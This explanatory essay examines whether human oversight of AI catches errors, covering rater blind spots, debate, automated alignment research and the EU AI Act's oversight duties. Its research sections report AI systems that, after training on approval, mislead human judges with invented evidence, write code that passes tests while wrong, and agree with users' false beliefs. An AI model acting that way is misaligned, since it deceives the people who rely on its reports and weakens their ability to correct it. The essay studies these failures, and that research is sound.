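Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in 1,000 answers, and raters catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones.

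| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Raters miss | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 26 | 74% |
| Training removes most obvious errors | 8 | 20 | 19 | 33% |
| Training also doubles the subtle errors | 8 | 40 | 37 | 23% |

In the second row, the model has improved, although the raters catch a much smaller share of its errors. In the last row, the model makes about half as many errors as before training, but more get past the raters. A developer who counted only the caught errors would see a fall from 74 to 11 and might conclude that the model had become much safer.

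Selection can also make a model more truthful. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the belief. The researchers took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most of the questions, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%.

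They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. On questions where the reward model had learned from people to favour agreement, choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user's false belief. On the other questions, it made the chosen reply more likely to correct the user.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

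*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings makes a model's errors harder to catch. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
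|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the answers were correct hardly more often. The story model got better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' own tests even when the code was wrong.

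Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the story.

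Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in the setting with general preferences and switched to a newer model that could read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the part with human judges, so they have not shown that the trained model's remaining errors were easy to catch. They agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

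The percentages from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much normal training misleads people. The two results suggest that training rewards persuasion most when the reward model lacks the information needed to identify the right answer. Supplying that information may help more than collecting more ratings.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight and training could make each other worse:

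1. An overseer gets tired and approves an agent's plans without much thought.
2. The developer treats these approvals as evidence of success and uses them in training.
3. Training favours whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
4. These are easy to skim, so overseers check even less.

They argue for this loop but have not measured it, and they call it "potential". Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is evidence for the first step. But nobody has observed the whole loop in a real system, and it can form only if the developer trains on approvals or on a measure derived from them.

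A developer who used the testers' decisions as training data would have labelled 86% of the dangerous commands as acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues say developers should compare approvals with an independent measure of oversight before relying on them. Planted errors could provide that measure. They also suggest checking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue, which would be a warning that the loop had started.

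### Debate between two AI systems

Better data will not help if nobody can tell whether an answer is right. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes methods, known as scalable oversight, that try to reduce a hard question to easier ones that people can judge. One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides which one won, and the developers train both systems to win.

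Suppose one system claims a 5,000-line program is safe, and the judge has no time to read it all. The other system points to one line and argues that it lets anyone read customers' passwords. The two systems argue about that line until the judge only has to decide whether the line checks who is asking. The other system needs to find just one real flaw, so a false claim should be hard to defend.

However, experiments in which people played the debaters showed that a dishonest debater could win with ambiguous language or a complicated argument whose flaw was hard to find. The judge also has to answer the final, small question correctly. If judges tend to misunderstand certain lines of code, a debater can win by steering the argument to one of those lines.

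### Allowing for a judge who is sometimes wrong

In May 2025, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to make debate tolerate such mistakes. It works like this, with two AI systems called Alice and Bob:

1. The designers assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of some set of questions. They do not know which ones.
2. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it.
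3. Bob chooses which of the judge's answers to overrule, but these may cover no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions.
4. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.
5. The designers accept Alice's statement only if her argument survives.

If Alice's argument survives every set of changes that Bob is allowed to make, it also survives the set that corrects the judge's real mistakes, so the designers don't need to find those mistakes.

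Bob cannot list every possible question in advance, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate. The designers can ask this copy whether it would overrule a given answer, and test it on a sample of questions to make sure it does not overrule too many answers. But the copy would have to decide how to treat questions that the debate has not yet reached, which could be very hard.

The protection also depends on which set of questions the designers use to define $\varepsilon$. Suppose a judge gets 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, or 1%, and all 100 are about what happens when two programs change the same file at once. Debaters learn that they can win by steering towards this subject. If half of the questions they raise are about it, the judge gets half of them wrong, although a test on ordinary questions would still show 99% accuracy. If a debate depends on five small questions,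 the chance that the judge gets all five right falls from 95% to 3%.

Suppose the debates put 200 questions to this judge, who gets 100 wrong. If Bob may overrule 1% of the questions asked, he can change only two answers. If he may instead overrule 1% of ordinary questions, he can overrule the judge on the whole subject. This restores the protection, but Alice can no longer prove anything that depends on two programs changing the same file. The designers also need to know what ordinary questions look like. Irving points out that they may not know this, although they can always see which questions the debates produce.

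In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known right answer to check the judge's against. Irving gave two options. Where more time and expertise produce more accurate answers, designers can compare an ordinary judge with a team of experts, as long as they know which set of questions to sample from. Otherwise, they can raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It bases $\varepsilon$ on what still allows useful progress rather than on how often the judge is wrong.

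Dai also worried that very few arguments would survive. With 10,000 equally common questions and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's argument rests on only 20 of the questions, Bob can overrule the answers to all 20. Irving's reply did not address this. The proposal therefore helps to state what a safe debate would require, but it does not yet give designers a number to use.

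### Do people judge better with an AI's help?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. The result looked like evidence that people could supervise a model that knew more than they did.

In the test of factual knowledge, however, people did best when they did not talk to the model. They exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove their explanation. The researchers found no such pattern in a second task, which used long stories.

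Copying a model's answers can look like good oversight. Suppose a person faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers. They know 30 of the answers and guess the rest, which gives about 65 right. The model gets 75 right. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the other 70, the pair gets about 82 right, even though the person has not found a flaw in any of the model's arguments. On the questions the person cannot answer, the pair is only as reliable as the model.

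Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using models from 2023.

| | People and questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 192 people consulted GPT-3.5, and half also saw its arguments for both answers | 69% right without the arguments and 73% with them, compared with 75% for the model alone |
| Main experiment | 106 people answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and half also had AI-written research advice | 74% right without the advice and 73% with it, compared with 75% for GPT-4's answers |

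In the main experiment, people saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. It resembles automation bias, except that these participants did look for further evidence.

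The research had some value, because confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. The advice was mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better advice or more knowledgeable judges might have produced a different result. Neither experiment tested a full debate.

### Errors in automated safety research

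AI companies increasingly use AI agents for research, including research on whether the next AI system will be safe. Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it.

Their argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a much larger one. If researchers train agents on their own judgements of such work, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to the researchers. The remaining errors will then tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, use arguments that people cannot follow, and produce more papers than anyone can review carefully.

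Correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that ten papers each suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

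Human scientists also make systematic errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because a company could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

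Their paper makes an argument about future research and does not measure how many such errors exist now. They accept that people can still catch many of the errors current agents make. Some of the work is also easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. The argument is most convincing for the final judgement of whether a system is safe, because neither a proof nor a working program can settle how strong the evidence is as a whole.

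### The case for AI-assisted judging

An AI assistant can be worth using even if the raters it helps still make mistakes. Raters who work alone have the same weaknesses and less information. They already miss many errors, and they will probably miss more as AI systems take on harder work.

Debate also makes AI systems' ability to adapt useful to the judge. Ordinary training on ratings can reward a model for errors that people overlook. If developers also reward an opponent for exposing those errors, the opponent should get better at finding them as the first model gets better at producing them. This gives the judge help that a valve inspector doesn't have. But the opponent may miss errors that both systems make because they share the same training, and it will learn to persuade the judge as well as to find flaws.

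There is also evidence that a model can outperform the people or systems that trained it. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in some simple mathematical settings, a student trained on a weaker teacher's imperfect labels becomes more accurate than the teacher. One reason is that the student can combine what the teacher gets right with broader knowledge from its earlier training. In experiments reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the strongest students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. The researchers expected worse results where a teacher's mistakes were easy to imitate, so systematic errors remain a danger.

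Studies with human judges give debate some direct support. Recchia and colleagues cite two in which people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI system that argued for the wrong answer half the time. That baseline is easy to beat, because a real system is usually right, and people who accept its answers will be right just as often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar method did better than people who had only heard a leading model argue for its own best answer.

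Breaking a hard judgement into smaller questions can help even when some of those questions remain difficult. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people only need to answer the smaller questions more reliably than the original one. To test this, they suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already solve, so that researchers know which judgements are right. An assistant that helped people reject wrong answers in such a test, without making them reject many more right ones, would be a good candidate for use in training.

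## Does the law ask for oversight that people can deliver?

Organisations may be legally required to appoint human overseers, though they can choose whether to test them. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of every high-risk AI system, but it does not specify what share of errors the overseers must catch. Critics argue that laws of this kind require people to do a job they cannot do.

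### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are for sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice. It also covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to enable overseers to

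- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system in a safe state, with a button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

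These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But neither article mentions the overseer's incentives. A deployer could arguably reward staff for speed, as Robodebt's managers did, and still comply with the wording.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, both may know that the system has reported a match, which could lead them to the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

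None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses, but EU lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| High-risk systems | Date by which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using a recruitment tool from 2026 for years without meeting the new duties.

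One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These "harmonised standards" are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Articles 14 and 26 do not define a test of effective oversight, so the standards could add one or leave the question open. The Commission must also publish guidelines on both articles.

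### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. But the deployer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

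They also expect some providers to treat a simple notice as enough to meet the duty. A line in the manual would probably achieve little, since even a reminder before a simulated flight did not stop most pilots from acting on a false engine-fire warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a warning that has no effect should not satisfy it.

A regulator would still find a breach hard to prove. One wrong approval does not show that the overseer was biased, and re-creating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the overseers' working conditions and the time spent on each decision.

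They propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change with the evidence. The best check would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would require such tests for every high-risk system because of the cost. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. It could show, for example, whether reviewers have enough time, but not how many errors they catch.

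These duties may not apply to some systems. A provider can decide that a system for a sensitive use is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them.

### Green's argument against oversight requirements

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including the draft AI Act, call for meaningful human involvement.

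Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice, but typically to detain people it had recommended for release. A rule against "solely" automated decisions is weaker still, because an agency can get round it by having someone sign each decision.

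The second criticism is that oversight requirements make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of a defendant named Loomis because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

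The first criticism is too strong if it means that overseers achieve nothing. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The second criticism would apply even if overseers were fairly good, because it concerns what officials neglect after appointing them. Green supports it with court reasoning, policy documents and individual cases, which do not show how often oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems.

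The AI Act partly answers this criticism. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after providers have met the other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. Providers cannot lawfully skip those requirements by relying on an overseer.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Green would replace the general requirement with what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would have to justify it first:

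1. The agency asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. People alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is poor.
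3. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency tests them together, first with volunteers and then with the staff who would do the job. It goes ahead only if decisions improve and the overseers can do what the agency expects of them.
4. It publishes the evidence and seeks approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018, with the city council making the decision.
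5. After adoption, it keeps monitoring how staff use the algorithm, including whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

Green assumes that oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. The closest duty in the AI Act is an impact assessment that public bodies and some private deployers must complete before first use. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the assessment must describe the oversight measures, but a description does not show that they work.

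Waiting for evidence can also do harm. Suppose that an agency's staff get 800 of 10,000 decisions a year wrong and would get 500 wrong with an algorithm's help. Delaying the algorithm for a year of testing and public debate would then lead to 300 avoidable errors. But if the algorithm would have raised the number of errors to 1,000, the same delay would prevent 200 errors. The agency cannot know in advance whether the algorithm will reduce errors, but it could limit the risk by first using it for a randomly chosen share of cases, as the Swedish mammography trial did with AI-supported reading.

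### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer may take the blame for other people's decisions. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice disrupted the airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Pilot error was part of the cause, but EDPS notes that the pilots had not been adequately trained to fly without automation in such a situation. Elish argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so a system that depends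 on their doing so is partly responsible when they fail.

Green describes a similar dispute in Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could and should have looked for other evidence, but their superiors had chosen to give them a system with that error rate.

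Elish developed the idea from prominent accidents and their press coverage. Such cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does. The shift is not inevitable, since US investigators looked beyond the operator to Uber in the Tempe crash, and beyond the pilots to Boeing in the 737 MAX crashes.

Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use AI agents. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control". A user who can't tell what a command will do has little control, but approving it leaves a record that makes the user look responsible. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to the records of an incident and have someone independent review them. The EDPS advises investigators to ask why an overseer had so many alerts, not only why that person missed one.

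### Reasons for oversight besides catching errors

An overseer who misses many errors may still be valuable in other ways, for example by handling cases that the designer's rules do not fit. EDPS gives the example of a benefits claim in which the income records conflict or the claimant's hardship is undocumented. An official can ask the claimant what happened, while an algorithm with fixed rules may reject the claim. But the official has to find out that the case is unusual, and EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot recognise the limits of their own abilities.

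People also need a way to contest decisions about them. Someone who appeals can provide facts that neither the system nor the overseer had, so an appeal may reveal an error that routine approval missed. But the reviewer needs the power to correct the error. In 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of students in England lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it was used. Green adds that a right to appeal helps only after the harm has begun, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to use it.

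Dignity is another reason for human oversight. Many people find it dehumanising to have a machine judge them, and some philosophers argue that justice requires a person to consider the individual case. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may reasonably accept some human errors to keep people in charge. This would justify having a human decide even when a machine is somewhat more accurate.

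But the argument from dignity supports having a person who considers the case, not one who approves whatever the system recommends. The EU's top court took a similar view of credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. It held that a score counts as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies on it decisively, even if an employee formally has the final say. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions in this sense.

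Human involvement does not guarantee fairness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. The EDPS still supports human oversight as one safeguard among several, but not as a way to make up for a defective system.

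Finally, oversight can make somebody answerable for a decision. That should include the managers who chose the system and set the overseer's workload. If only the overseer is answerable, they become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

### Appointing an overseer or proving a result

Compliance with a duty to appoint a qualified overseer is easy to check but is weak evidence of safety. Suppose two banks use the same AI system, which wrongly refuses 1,000 of 100,000 loan applicants.

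| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals by the AI system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Corrected by overseers | 600 | 50 |
| New wrongful refusals by overseers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 500 | 1,050 |

Both banks may have appointed trained people with the authority to override the system. According to the privacy association IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A duty to show that oversight at least halves the number of wrongful refusals would distinguish the two banks and reveal that the second bank's overseers make matters worse.

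The law should limit the harm that an AI and its overseer together let through, though, rather than set one minimum hit rate for all overseers. A less attentive overseer of a safer AI may let fewer errors through, and a company could meet a limit on harm by improving the AI, the overseer or both.

Someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Standards bodies have technical expertise, but Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry may capture them. The AI Act also combines the traditions of product safety law, which sets a baseline of acceptable risk, and fundamental rights law, which requires any interference with someone's rights to be proportionate. It would be sensible for elected bodies to set the limits and for standards bodies to specify how to measure performance against them.

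Not everything can have a numerical limit. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of a recruitment system promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But selecting one more woman would have closed the gap, and an overseer might reasonably judge the process fair. EU courts also rely more on context than on statistics to decide what counts as discrimination. Where people disagree about the right answer, a regulator can check whether overseers had the time, information and authority to consider each case, but cannot calculate a meaningful miss rate.

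For clearer errors, a regulator could ask for

- the results of tests with planted errors, including the number of needless interventions;
- a comparison of decisions made with and without the overseer;
- records of workload and time spent on each case;
- proof that an override takes effect quickly enough to prevent harm.

The law should also require data to support any assumption about human performance. The FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times seems to have lacked such data.

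Override rates would be less informative about the quality of oversight. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean officers rarely think for themselves, or that the system is usually right. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with a system as a sign of meaningful oversight, but Green objects that a system needing many overrides should be improved or withdrawn.

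The 2026 regulation gives the EU's AI Office some of the powers it would need to collect such evidence. For the systems it supervises, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, the office can demand access and explanations and appoint outside auditors. It could therefore ask a company how many errors its overseers catch, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires the company to have measured this.
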